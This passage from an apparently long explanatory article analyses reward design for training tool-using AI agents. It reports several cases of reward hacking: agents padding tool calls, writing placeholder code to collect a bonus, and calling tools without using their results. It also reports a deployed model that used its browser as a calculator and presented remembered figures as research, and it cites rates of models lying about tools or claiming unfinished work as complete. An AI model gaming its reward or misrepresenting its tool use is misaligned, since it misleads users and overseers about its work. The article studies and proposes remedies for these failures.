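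In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a task has four linked subgoals, and a mistake on the first lowers progress from 1 to 0.376. Suppose the agent recovers in two steps, first to 0.75 and then to 1. Without clipping, the rewards are −0.624, +0.374 and +0.25, which sum to zero. With clipping, they are −0.3, +0.3 and +0.25, so the agent gains 0.25 by making and correcting a mistake. Chen and colleagues say they do not claim the theorem's guarantee for the reward they used.

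The reward still worked well on household tasks. A small model succeeded on 96.9 per cent of them, compared with 86.9 per cent under an existing method with the same training budget, though each figure comes from a single training run. On questions that required searching for facts, an agent whose only added reward was for progress eventually searched again and again without answering. It beat the existing method only when Chen and colleagues also added rewards for committing to an answer.

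### Extra calls that cost nothing

In all these mathematics and agent experiments, the danger was that the agent could collect the same reward more than once. The chemistry agent described earlier could not do that, yet it padded its work far more than the software agents did. To see how the reward affected behaviour, Dariani and colleagues trained the same model under several different rewards, without first showing it examples of good solutions. Each reward was based at least partly on the reference calls for each question.

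One reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. An agent that made all of them received the maximum reward. Repeating a correct call added nothing to the reward, and other calls carried no penalty.

After 100 training steps with this reward, the agent made the 18.33 calls per question mentioned earlier, when 3.15 were needed. In 49.6 per cent of those calls it used a tool it had already used. It found 98 per cent of the right tools, but only about a fifth of its calls were to tools on the list. In 97 per cent of attempts it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer, so it could have answered at most 3 per cent of the questions correctly. Before training, the model had answered 54 per cent correctly with roughly three calls per question, judging by its precision and recall.

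An extra call might match a reference call that the agent had missed, and there was no penalty if it did not. Stopping ruled out any further matches. The reward also did not depend on the final answer, so the agent lost nothing by never reaching one.

Dariani and colleagues fixed this by including precision, the share of the agent's calls that were on the reference list. They combined precision and recall in a standard measure called F1:

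F1 = 2m / (n + g)

Here m is the number of matching calls, n is the number of calls the agent made and g is the number of reference calls. Suppose the reference list has three calls and the agent has made two, both correct. Its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.8. A third call raises F1 to 1 if it matches and lowers it to 0.67 if it doesn't, so it raises the expected F1 only if its chance of matching is above 40 per cent. If the reward were recall alone, a third call with any chance of matching would raise the expected reward.

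The effect was large:

| Reward | Calls per question | Repeated tools | Attempts without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97% |
| F1, tool names only | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| F1, names and arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| F1, plus values reported in the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

The lack of a penalty for extra calls can therefore be enough to cause padding, even when the reward has an upper limit and includes no bonus for each call. The version of F1 in the second row counted each tool name only once, so repeating a tool carried no penalty there either, yet the agent almost never did it. This is probably because a repeat could not improve that score, whereas under recall a second attempt with different arguments might match a missing call. Calls that carry no penalty seem most likely to lead to padding when they also have some chance of earning a reward.

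The experiment used one model and 200 test questions, but the gap between 18 calls and 3 is too large to be due to chance in the questions. It is less clear that rewarding the right calls produces better answers. When Dariani and colleagues first trained models on worked examples and then applied the F1 reward, the calls improved in both of their main models. The share of correct answers rose from 65.5 to 68.5 per cent in one and fell from 69.5 to 64 per cent in the other. Both changes are small for a test of this size. The fall would fit quality erosion, since this reward did not depend on the answer.

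Adding the answer to the reward did not solve the problem, because the checking program required exact digits. The agent reported 92 per cent of numerical results to within 1 per cent, but only 57 per cent matched exactly, so training often penalized answers that a chemist would accept. A precision term also requires a list of the correct calls for each training question. The chemistry benchmark supplied one, but many tasks can be solved by several sequences of calls, and a reward based on a single list would penalize the other correct sequences.

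## Bonuses for using visual tools

Developers who train models to inspect images seldom have a list of correct tool calls like the one Dariani and colleagues used, because several close-ups may reveal the same answer. Some have therefore used a cruder reward, a bonus for using a visual tool at all.

The most common visual tool crops an image and enlarges the result. To read a distant street sign, the model writes the coordinates of a rectangle around it, and the software adds the enlarged crop to the conversation. The model then answers or crops the image again. Other models write Python code, which can also rotate an image, raise its contrast or take measurements from it.

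Some questions plainly need a tool. In *Thinking with Programming Vision*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on reading text in images. It scored 83.1 on the original images but 12.9 when they were flipped vertically, though one line of code can undo the flip. Cropping typically raises accuracy by only 2 to 5 per cent, according to Guo and colleagues, and they note that training without tools can match that gain. Rewarding only right answers may therefore do little to keep a model cropping.

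### The DeepEyes rule

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to crop images while it reasoned. In early attempts the model rarely zoomed in, and often chose an unhelpful region when it did. They responded with a single, conditional bonus:

R = R_accuracy + R_format + λ · [right answer and at least one crop]

The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and R_format penalizes badly structured replies. Zheng and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives, one without the bonus and one that paid it whether or not the answer was right. They also trained a model on the same questions with no tool. The tests were V*, which asks about small details in large photographs, and two sets of high-resolution images called HR-Bench. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

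| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| No tool | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Tool, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Tool, bonus for any call | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Tool, bonus for a call and a right answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped cropping. When the bonus did not depend on the answer, the model kept cropping but stayed at a basic level. When it did, the model cropped more and wrote longer, more informative responses.

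The comparison with the run without a bonus probably overstates the bonus's effect. The model from that run scored 53.4 per cent on the 4K images, well below even the untrained model. Giving up the tool cannot by itself explain this, since the model with no tool scored 75.4 per cent, so something else may have gone wrong in that run. The model with the conditional bonus scored 1.6 percentage points higher than the model with no tool on V*, 0.3 lower on the 4K images and 11.8 higher on the 8K images. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model with no tool did badly on the 8K images because the training data contained no images that large. Cropping would help there because it turns part of a huge image into one of a more familiar size.

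Under the conditional bonus, the model cropped more and more during the first 20 training steps, but often in the wrong place. From step 20 to step 45 it cropped frequently and much more accurately. After that it cropped less often while its accuracy stayed high. The rule allows this decline because a second crop earns no extra bonus.

### One placeholder per question

Several of the same researchers then tried the bonus on a harder skill. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write Python code and search the web. They began with pilot runs that trained Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning alone.

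In the first run, which had no bonus, the model occasionally tried to write code, but the code was often faulty or failed to run. It gradually stopped writing code and instead reasoned briefly before answering. Hong, Zhao and colleagues then added the DeepEyes bonus, adapted to reward writing code. Early in training, the model wrote correct, working programs. But as training went on, it settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments, which a computer skips. A line such as "# analyse the image" would count as a block.

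GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why the model stopped at one code block. Suppose four rollouts all give the right answer and the bonus λ is 0.1. One contains a working program, one a placeholder comment, one three blocks of code and one no code at all. The first three earn 1.1 and the last earns 1. Their advantages are about +0.58 for each rollout with code and −1.73 for the one without. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards writing a block, but it rewards a comment as much as a program and one block as much as three. A smaller λ would give the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

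Once every rollout contains a block, all right answers get the same bonus. Adding a second block would not raise the reward, and dropping the first would lose the bonus. Code that does something can fail or return a misleading result, so if the model could not yet get much help from its programs, a block that did nothing was the least likely to spoil a right answer. This last point is an inference from the reward, and the pilot runs did not test it separately.

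The token bill payments at Wells Fargo followed the same logic, since a second payment would not have increased the sales count. By contrast, the rollout with three blocks would have earned 1.3 under Zhao and colleagues' linear bonus of 0.1 per program.

A reward with several parts can lead a model to make multiple useless tool calls. Guo and colleagues rewarded their model for the first correct use of each tool that a question required. They also rewarded each improvement in how well a crop matched the target region. They observed a model rotating images that were already upright, and adjusting a crop long after it had found the answer. A model could also try rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees one after another to collect the reward for the correct one. Guo and colleagues therefore allowed one more turn than the number of required tools and penalized any further turns.

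Hong, Zhao and colleagues dropped the bonus when training their final model. They first trained it on worked examples by stronger models, keeping only examples with correct answers and code that ran without errors. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only accuracy and format. During this stage the model used tools on fewer questions, but the number of calls still varied widely and was higher on difficult questions. Accuracy on V* rose from 78.5 to 81.8 per cent.

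The same rule worked better for cropping, perhaps because Qwen2.5-VL could already locate objects in an image and so had some chance of choosing a useful region when it tried to crop. It could not already write reliable code for images, and it learned to do so from the worked examples, not from the bonus.

### Help and harm from extra calls

A right answer after a crop doesn't prove that the crop helped, because the model might have answered correctly without it. A crop can also mislead a model that would otherwise have been right. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* separates these effects by testing each model repeatedly during training, with and without the cropping tool. The net effect of the calls on accuracy is

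F · c_F · h − S · c_S · d

F is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool, c_F is how often it crops on those questions, and h is how often it is then right. S is the share it gets right without the tool, c_S is how often it crops on those, and d is how often it is then wrong. (The full calculation also counts answers that change when the tool is available but the model does not call it.)

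The study used two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training in cropping, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, which did. The researchers trained each model in three ways: with no tool, with the tool and a reward for right answers, and with the tool, the same reward and a further 0.1 for right answers that included a crop. They averaged the results over V*, the two sets in HR-Bench and three levels of another visual search test, VisualProbe.

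The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL crop much more often, both on questions it would have got wrong and on those it could already answer. Cropping corrected more wrong answers as a result, but it also made more right answers wrong. The model became only modestly better at using a crop to correct a wrong answer. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool.

How much extra calls help depends on how accurate the model is without them. After training on right answers alone, Qwen2.5-VL cropped on some questions it had failed without the tool and corrected 13.2 per cent of them. It also cropped on some it had answered correctly and got 4.4 per cent of those wrong. If a bonus increased cropping equally on both kinds of question and these rates stayed the same, the extra calls would raise accuracy only for a model that failed more than a quarter of all questions without the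 tool. Qwen2.5-VL failed about 37 per cent, so its accuracy would still rise slightly, while a model that failed 20 per cent would become slightly less accurate.

Most of the improvement in this study came from better answers without the tool. When Qwen2.5-VL was trained with a reward only for right answers, its accuracy without cropping rose from 48.4 to 63.4 per cent. Its accuracy with the tool rose more, from 41.9 to 65.4 per cent, but largely because cropping had stopped doing harm. Before training, cropping had caused the model to get about 40 per cent of the questions wrong that it would have got right without the tool.

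The study also gives some support to encouraging calls. Two of the researchers examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after this training, with or without the tool. They judged that the model should have cropped in 82 of 100 sampled cases where it had not. But of the 99 cases where it had cropped, 52 crops missed the right region, and another 37 showed what was needed but the model still answered incorrectly. A bonus for calling the tool addresses the missing crops but not the other two problems.

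### Frequency and variety

*Diversity Over Frequency* includes a more direct test of the DeepEyes bonus. The test starts with Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other developers had already trained to zoom in repeatedly. The researchers trained Mini-o3 further on about 1,200 questions about space and direction, such as which of two objects a man in a photograph is facing. Zooming may help with such questions, but the model also has to understand the whole scene.

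The main test, 3DSRBench, has 5,250 questions of this kind. CV-Bench-3D tests the perception of depth. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | Rollouts using the tool, start to end | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not reported | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| Right answers only | 20 to 2 | 59.2 | 76.7 |
| Right answers, tool banned | 0 | 58.1 | not reported |
| DeepEyes bonus | 20 to 100 | 59.9 | 74.5 |
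| Variety encouraged | 20 to 3 | 62.9 | 78.8 |
| Variety encouraged, tool banned | 0 | 57.8 | not reported |

Every rollout came to use the tool with the bonus, but accuracy on the main test was only 0.7 points higher than without the bonus. Even that gain is doubtful because of how the answers were graded. A language model matched the written answers to the multiple-choice options. When people checked 128 of its decisions for each of three training methods, they disagreed with 2.3 per cent under ordinary training and 6.25 per cent under the bonus. On CV-Bench-3D, the model scored 2.2 points lower with the bonus than with ordinary training.

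A different bonus shrinks as the model uses the tool more often on a question, and disappears once use passes a set level. It also drove tool use to almost 100 per cent, within 20 training steps. It too raised accuracy only marginally, so the modest benefit was not unique to the DeepEyes formula.

The extra crops seem to have added little because they showed much the same thing. After 40 training steps, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the model with ordinary training. For crops from different attempts at the same question, the area two crops shared divided by the total area they covered averaged 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without it. The wording of the reasoning before each crop also became more repetitive under both methods.

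To encourage variety, the researchers added a term to the training objective based on entropy. Entropy is high when the model gives many possible next words a reasonable chance, and low when it nearly always chooses the same one. The weight on this term was

λₜ = 0.03 × max(0.9 − Hₜ, 0)

where Hₜ is the average entropy at training step t. The term has an effect only when entropy falls below 0.9, and it does not reward any particular action.

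The average overlap between crops fell to 0.494. In one example, the model with ordinary training repeatedly cropped the same man's upper body, while the model with the entropy term also looked at the pushchair the question was about. By the end of training, the model with the entropy term used the tool in only 3 per cent of rollouts, yet it had the highest accuracy on both tests.

The entropy term's 3-point lead over the bonus on 3DSRBench may be slightly overstated, because the 62.9 per cent is the best score during training, whereas the figure for ordinary training is the level at which accuracy settled. But the same order appeared in a separate experiment on medical images, with a different model and a wider set of tools. Accuracy was 46.3 per cent under ordinary training, 47.2 with the bonus and 48.8 with the entropy term.

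### Answers that do not depend on the crop

In August 2026, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, examined whether models use the crops they request. They ran six trained models on five tests and replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the image. If an answer depends on what the crop shows, accuracy should fall. For five of the models, the percentages of right answers on V* were:

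| Model | No tool | Requested crops | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |

On V*, DeepEyes did equally well with the right crops, the wrong crops and no tool. On the other four tests, random crops changed its accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.3 points. Its V* score was well below the 90.1 per cent that Zheng and colleagues reported, which suggests that the testing set-up can change scores by more than the 2.7 points separating their runs with and without the bonus.

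The large drops in accuracy for Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B overstate how much those models relied on each crop. The models often detected that a crop was not the one they had requested and made another request, and Mini-o3 ran out of calls in 84.8 per cent of its attempts. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer once their calls ran out, accuracy recovered only partly, so at least some of the loss is consistent with missing visual information.

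In a finer test, Wang and colleagues changed one crop at a time and measured the gap between the probabilities the model gave to the right option and to the most likely wrong one. In DeepEyes, the requested crop widened this gap by 0.412 on average, while a random crop widened it by 0.359. About 87% of the increase therefore did not depend on seeing the relevant part of the image.

They classified 72.8 per cent of DeepEyes's attempts on V* as "calling without looking". In these, either the model strongly favoured the right answer before its first call, or none of its crops improved the gap by at least 0.01 more than a random crop did. The model used the tool effectively in only 7.9 per cent of attempts and made no call in the remaining 19.3 per cent. When it did call the tool, it nearly always did so just once, as expected from the reward. The crops were real images, unlike the placeholder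 comments, but most had little effect on the answer.

The audit does not establish that the bonus caused this. Qwen3-VL-8B fell into the same category in 70.7 per cent of its attempts, mostly because it was already confident of the right answer. Pixel Reasoner's developers trained it with the shrinking bonus described above, yet random crops lowered its accuracy by 15.1 points on one of the five tests. The models also differ in training data and, in some cases, in the base model.

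Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the outcome reward, which gives a right answer the same credit whether or not the model used the crop. They present this as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward. The DeepEyes bonus has the same weakness, because it depends on whether the model made a tool call and answered correctly, but not on whether the call led to the answer.

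### What early tool use can teach

A model may learn something from a tool that it later stops using. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, banning the tool throughout training lowered accuracy on 3DSRBench by 1.1 points, even though the model that could use it had almost stopped doing so by the end. When training included the entropy term, the ban lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Applying that term for only the first 60 training steps gave an accuracy of 62.5 per cent, close to the 62.9 per cent from applying it throughout. The researchers compare the tool to scaffolding that builders remove once a structure can stand.

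The effect did not appear in the visual search experiments. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4 per cent if it had trained without the tool and 63.6 per cent if it had trained with it. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8 and 68.1 per cent. Looking at different parts of a scene may teach a model more about how objects relate to one another than about finding small details, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

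These results support giving a model early access to tools, which does not always require a bonus. Mini-o3 already used its tool in a fifth of rollouts, so it had some experience to learn from. A bonus is easier to justify when a model hardly ever tries the tool or quickly gives it up. In the DeepEyesV2 pilot, the bonus produced working code for a while before the placeholders appeared. A developer could remove the bonus before that happens, or give it only for calls that helped, as the method CounterCredit does. Worked examples can also provide early experience, and they made the bonus unnecessary in the final DeepEyesV2 model.

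## Search agents that call tools without using the results

Wang and colleagues could test whether DeepEyes used its crops by swapping them for random ones, but someone reading a search agent's answer has no such test. The agent searches the web, writes a few lines of reasoning and answers, and the answer may look the same whether it came from the search results or from the model's training.

A model that ignores a tool's results is more likely to be right after a search than after a calculation. If it passes two eight-digit numbers to a code interpreter, the output is the answer, and a model that guesses instead will almost certainly be wrong. Search results are pages from which the model still has to find the answer, and it may not need them. Asked where the director of a certain film was born, a model may remember the birthplace from pretraining. It can then search for the film, ignore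 every page that comes back and still answer correctly.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and studies only search tools. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since models also fake code, as the placeholder comments in the DeepEyesV2 pilot showed. But anyone who read that code could see that it did nothing, whereas a search the agent ignored looks just like one it used.

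### Rewards for form and for the answer

Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking as earning high reward through well-formed calls and right answers while the agent's reasoning and actions do not depend on what the tools return. They found it under the usual reward for search agents:

R = λ·R_format + (1 − λ)·R_answer

R_format depends on whether the agent wrote its reasoning and tool calls in the required format, R_answer depends on whether the final answer is right, and λ sets their relative weight.

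In their view, such training mainly rewards calling tools. The formula only partly supports this, because no term in it grows with the number of calls. The more serious gap, which Wang and colleagues suspected in training with visual tools, is that no term depends on what the tools return. An agent that searches and then answers from memory therefore receives as much reward as one that reads the page.

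One symptom that Ma and colleagues describe is that an agent comes to rely on very few of its tools. They retrained DeepResearcher, an agent that other researchers had built to search the live web, with a wider set of tools. Web search returned titles, addresses and short extracts; a browser opened pages and summarized the relevant parts; and a third tool queried a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. The retrained agent, DeepResearcher+, made 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and 3.2 per cent to the browser, so it rarely opened the pages it found.

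They track this with the entropy of tool use,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the agent uses every tool equally and 0 if it uses only one. If the remaining 2.2 per cent of DeepResearcher+'s calls went to the knowledge graph, its H was about 0.22. Ma and colleagues suggest that whichever tool happens to earn reward early in training crowds out the others. This is weak evidence of hacking, though, because an agent can rely on one tool and still use everything it returns.

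The other, more direct symptom is that the agent's reasoning stays the same when the results change. Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's output with the single word "content", and DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and would now check something else. They report that this happened consistently, but they give only one example and no rate, so it is hard to say how often the agent ignored its results.

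### Numbered evidence and a spot check

The paper's remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, makes the agent state at every step which tool results it used. The software numbers each web page or paragraph that a tool returns. The agent must begin its next piece of reasoning by stating whether the results helped, yes or no, and then listing the numbers of the items it relied on.

A program then checks the form of this statement. A "yes" needs at least one citation, a "no" must have none, and every number cited must exist. A step scores 1 if it passes and −1 if it fails. The citation reward is the average of these scores over all the steps that follow a call, so three valid steps and nine valid steps both get a reward of 1. A sum would give them 3 and 9, which is the incentive that led Gao and colleagues' mathematics models to keep writing empty steps.

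Averaging the step scores still leaves a little room for padding. If valid steps score 1 and faulty steps score -1, an agent with one faulty step out of three averages 0.33, and six more valid steps would raise that to 0.78. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness when they divided a solution's score by its number of steps. Ma and colleagues allow at most ten steps, which limits the gain.

The citation reward also acts as a single bonus for calling a tool at all, because an agent that answers without calling one gets 0. The agent could earn the full citation reward by making one needless search and reporting that it didn't help, because a "no" with no citations passes every check.

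The next part of the reward discourages that. After each rollout, the software randomly picks one step with valid citations and alters the results the agent saw there. Let q be the probability the model assigns to "yes" given the real results, and q′ the probability given the altered ones.

- If the agent had answered yes, the software replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated topic, and the reward is q − q′.
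- If the agent had answered no, the software replaces one item with a passage that sounds relevant to the question, written by another language model, and the reward is q′ − q.

A model whose confidence in "yes" drops from 0.9 to 0.2 receives a reward of 0.7, while a drop only to 0.85 brings 0.05. A model that always answers "no" receives almost nothing. The check covers only part of the work but changes the reward for it, as checking did for the students in Shenzhen whom Heywood and colleagues fined for errors. It also takes little compute, because the software recalculates only the verdict and not the rest of the rollout.

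A model could still learn to give accurate verdicts on whether text is relevant and then answer from memory. The invented passage also need not be true, so this part of the reward may teach a model to rate plausible falsehoods as helpful.

The last part of the reward does look at the answer. A second language model scores, from 0 to 1, how well the cited items support it. Early in training this support score makes up most of the answer reward, and correctness gradually takes over:

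R_a = α·support + (1 − α)·correctness, with α = σ(κ(τ − c̄))

Here c̄ is a running average of how often the agent is right, τ is a threshold, κ sets how sharply the weight changes, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If τ were 0.5 and κ were 10, support would have a weight of 0.88 when the agent was right 30 per cent of the time and 0.12 when it was right 70 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues start with support because right answers are too rare at first to guide the training well.

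The total reward is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the format is invalid, so a correct answer contributes at most a third of the maximum. That limit matters less once every rollout in a group cites its evidence properly, because under GRPO the citation reward then stops affecting what the model learns.

### Accuracy against the retrained baseline

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, first on worked examples by GPT-5 in the citation format and then by reinforcement learning. The training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which ask for facts that the agent has to combine from several pages. A language model graded the answers, with these scores out of 100:

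| Test | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use, worked examples only | Proof-of-Use, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The full method beat DeepResearcher+ on every test, by an average of 7.2 points. On F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, the average lead was 4.6 points. Ma and colleagues used a language model to grade correctness in training as well as testing, so some of the 7.2-point lead may come from answers written in a way that such graders score highly. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the lead there is about five questions.

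It is less clear how much of the lead comes from the reward. Proof-of-Use began with GPT-5's worked examples, whereas Ma and colleagues trained DeepResearcher+ from scratch. Training on the examples alone produced a much weaker agent, so imitation alone can't explain the result, but the examples may have given reinforcement learning a better start. A run that began with the same examples and then used only the format and answer rewards would separate the two effects.

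In ablations, Ma and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Without the support score, training became very unstable and often collapsed in its later stages. With a fixed mix of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower performance. Altering the evidence at two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result, which suggests that the spot check helps.

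Ma and colleagues also tested the agents on medical questions, with a medical search tool that neither had used in training, and then added an irrelevant tool. On the BioASQ test, the irrelevant tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, but Proof-of-Use's score fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. On PQArefEval, DeepResearcher fell from 42.1 to 37.6 and Proof-of-Use from 48.7 to 48.3. Proof-of-Use had not been trained to avoid useless tools, but a habit of judging each result before going on would explain why its scores fell less.

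The same test counts against the strongest version of their claim, that DeepResearcher's answers did not depend on what its tools returned. If that were true, a useless tool could hardly have lowered its score by seven points. It also scored 38.9 on BioASQ, far above the 13.5 that a model scored without searching. DeepResearcher probably ignored its results some of the time and used them the rest, but the published figures don't show how often it did each.

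### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

GPT-5.1, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had a related fault when it reached the public in late 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described the fault as calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). The model used its browser tool as a calculator and behaved as though it had searched. For instance, a model asked what share of a country's people live in its capital might divide two remembered figures in the browser and present the result as research.

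Calculator hacking does not necessarily meet Ma and colleagues' definition. If the result of the division appears in the answer, changing that result would change the answer, so the model does depend on what the tool returned. Calculator hacking instead misleads the user about whether the model looked anything up.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, lists the behaviour among several kinds of deception under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The card does not explain further, but the name suggests that the model could avoid citing web pages by running a calculation. If so, a rule requiring citations could encourage tool calls that produce nothing to cite, and the citation part of the Proof-of-Use reward might do the same on its own.

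Williams and colleagues classify calculator hacking as reward hacking, as does OpenAI's summary of the same research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). That implies that something in training rewarded it. Neither source describes the reward, so they are not evidence that GPT-5.1 received a bonus for each tool call, or that any such bonus depended on a right answer.

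Calculator hacking was rare, but according to OpenAI's summary, its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study. GPT-5.2 did it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 35.2, or about one reply in 2,800. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from roughly 700,000 conversations in March 2026, so it reflects about 250 cases.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled these cases using both the reply and the private reasoning behind it. Users and outside researchers can't see that reasoning, so the fault is much harder for them to detect. The sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the separate service for software developers, so the rate may be different there.

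### A forecast that was 21 times too low

Williams and colleagues wanted to predict such rates before a model's release. They took conversations that users had held with the previous model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. They then counted how many of the new replies showed each fault. For GPT-5.4, they compared the forecasts with what happened after release, in cases per 100,000 replies:

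| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

"Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing results. It was about six times as common as calculator hacking, and Williams and colleagues forecast its rate very closely. Their forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20 they made. They predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

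In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI had taken its early estimates as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. (The forecast of 1.7 comes from a revised simulation in April, after the release but before the researchers looked at the outcomes, so the estimate behind the card may have been different.)

A forecast like this can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's real working conditions. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by rerunning GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, so that any gap between the simulated and observed rates couldn't come from a change in the conversations. They found that the simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5, so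 the simulation accounts for at least an eightfold error in the calculator hacking forecast.

The main suspected cause is that the researchers generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. They don't explain why calculator hacking was affected most. It depends on a browser tool, so a simulated browser that was missing or responded differently could easily have made the behaviour rarer. A developer who looks for empty tool calls in a test environment could miss them for the same reason, because the model may make them only when the tools work as they do for real users.

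Later system cards do not show whether forecasts of this behaviour have improved. In April, OpenAI repeated the check for deceptive behaviour in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and warned that the estimates probably still contained meaningful bias. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that a revised simulation had a median error of a factor of 1.2. That figure covers disallowed content, such as harassment, and because it is a median, it could stay low even if the simulation still missed one behaviour by a factor of 20.

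## Temporary bonuses and the training of an orchestrator

As an agent trained with Proof-of-Use gets more answers right, the reward for citing good evidence shrinks. A developer can fade out a per-action bonus in a similar way, rewarding an action while the model learns to use it and then training on the outcome alone. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this when it trained Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator, a model that splits a task into parts, creates a subagent to work on each part, and combines their results.

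Suppose a user wants the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 subjects. A single agent has to research one subject after another. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for a later version, describes an orchestrator that gave this job to 300 subagents working in parallel.

### Rewards for creating subagents and for finishing

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training only the orchestrator. The subagents are copies of the model from an earlier stage, and their parameters stay fixed. If they were trained too, a wrong final answer would not show whether the orchestrator had divided the task badly or a subagent had made a mistake. With fixed subagents, creating one is much like calling a tool, and the orchestrator treats its report much like the tool's output.

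The reward for an attempt is

R = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

where r_perf measures how well the orchestrator completed the task, r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents, and r_finish depends on the proportion of subagents that complete their part. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ both fall to zero during training.

The parallel term is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step at a time. Suppose that early in training it solves 50 per cent of tasks alone but only 40 per cent with subagents, because it is still bad at dividing work. An outcome reward of 1 for each success would then discourage it from creating subagents, and it would never get the practice it needs to improve. Adding a bonus of 0.2 for using subagents raises the average reward for attempts that use them to 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working alone.

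That bonus creates an incentive for spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many subagents without usefully dividing the task. Moonshot added the finish term to prevent this. The term discourages subtasks that no subagent can complete, but an orchestrator could still earn both bonuses by assigning pointless subtasks that are easy to complete. Fading out the bonuses removes the reward for these too.

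A fading bonus also needs a training method that preserves its size. Standard GRPO does not, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On a task where every attempt succeeds and only some use subagents, the bonus would keep its full effect until it reached zero. Moonshot's method subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus loses influence as it shrinks.

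### Critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can take, measured in critical steps. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of subagents that run at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

Here S_main,ₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ is the number taken by subagent i. Take a job that needs 52 steps of research and one step to write the answer. Handing out the work takes one more step:

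| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 53 | 53 |
| Three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps | 54 | 32 |
| Three subagents take 17, 17 and 18 steps | 54 | 20 |
| As in the second row, plus ten idle subagents taking 2 steps each | 74 | 32 |

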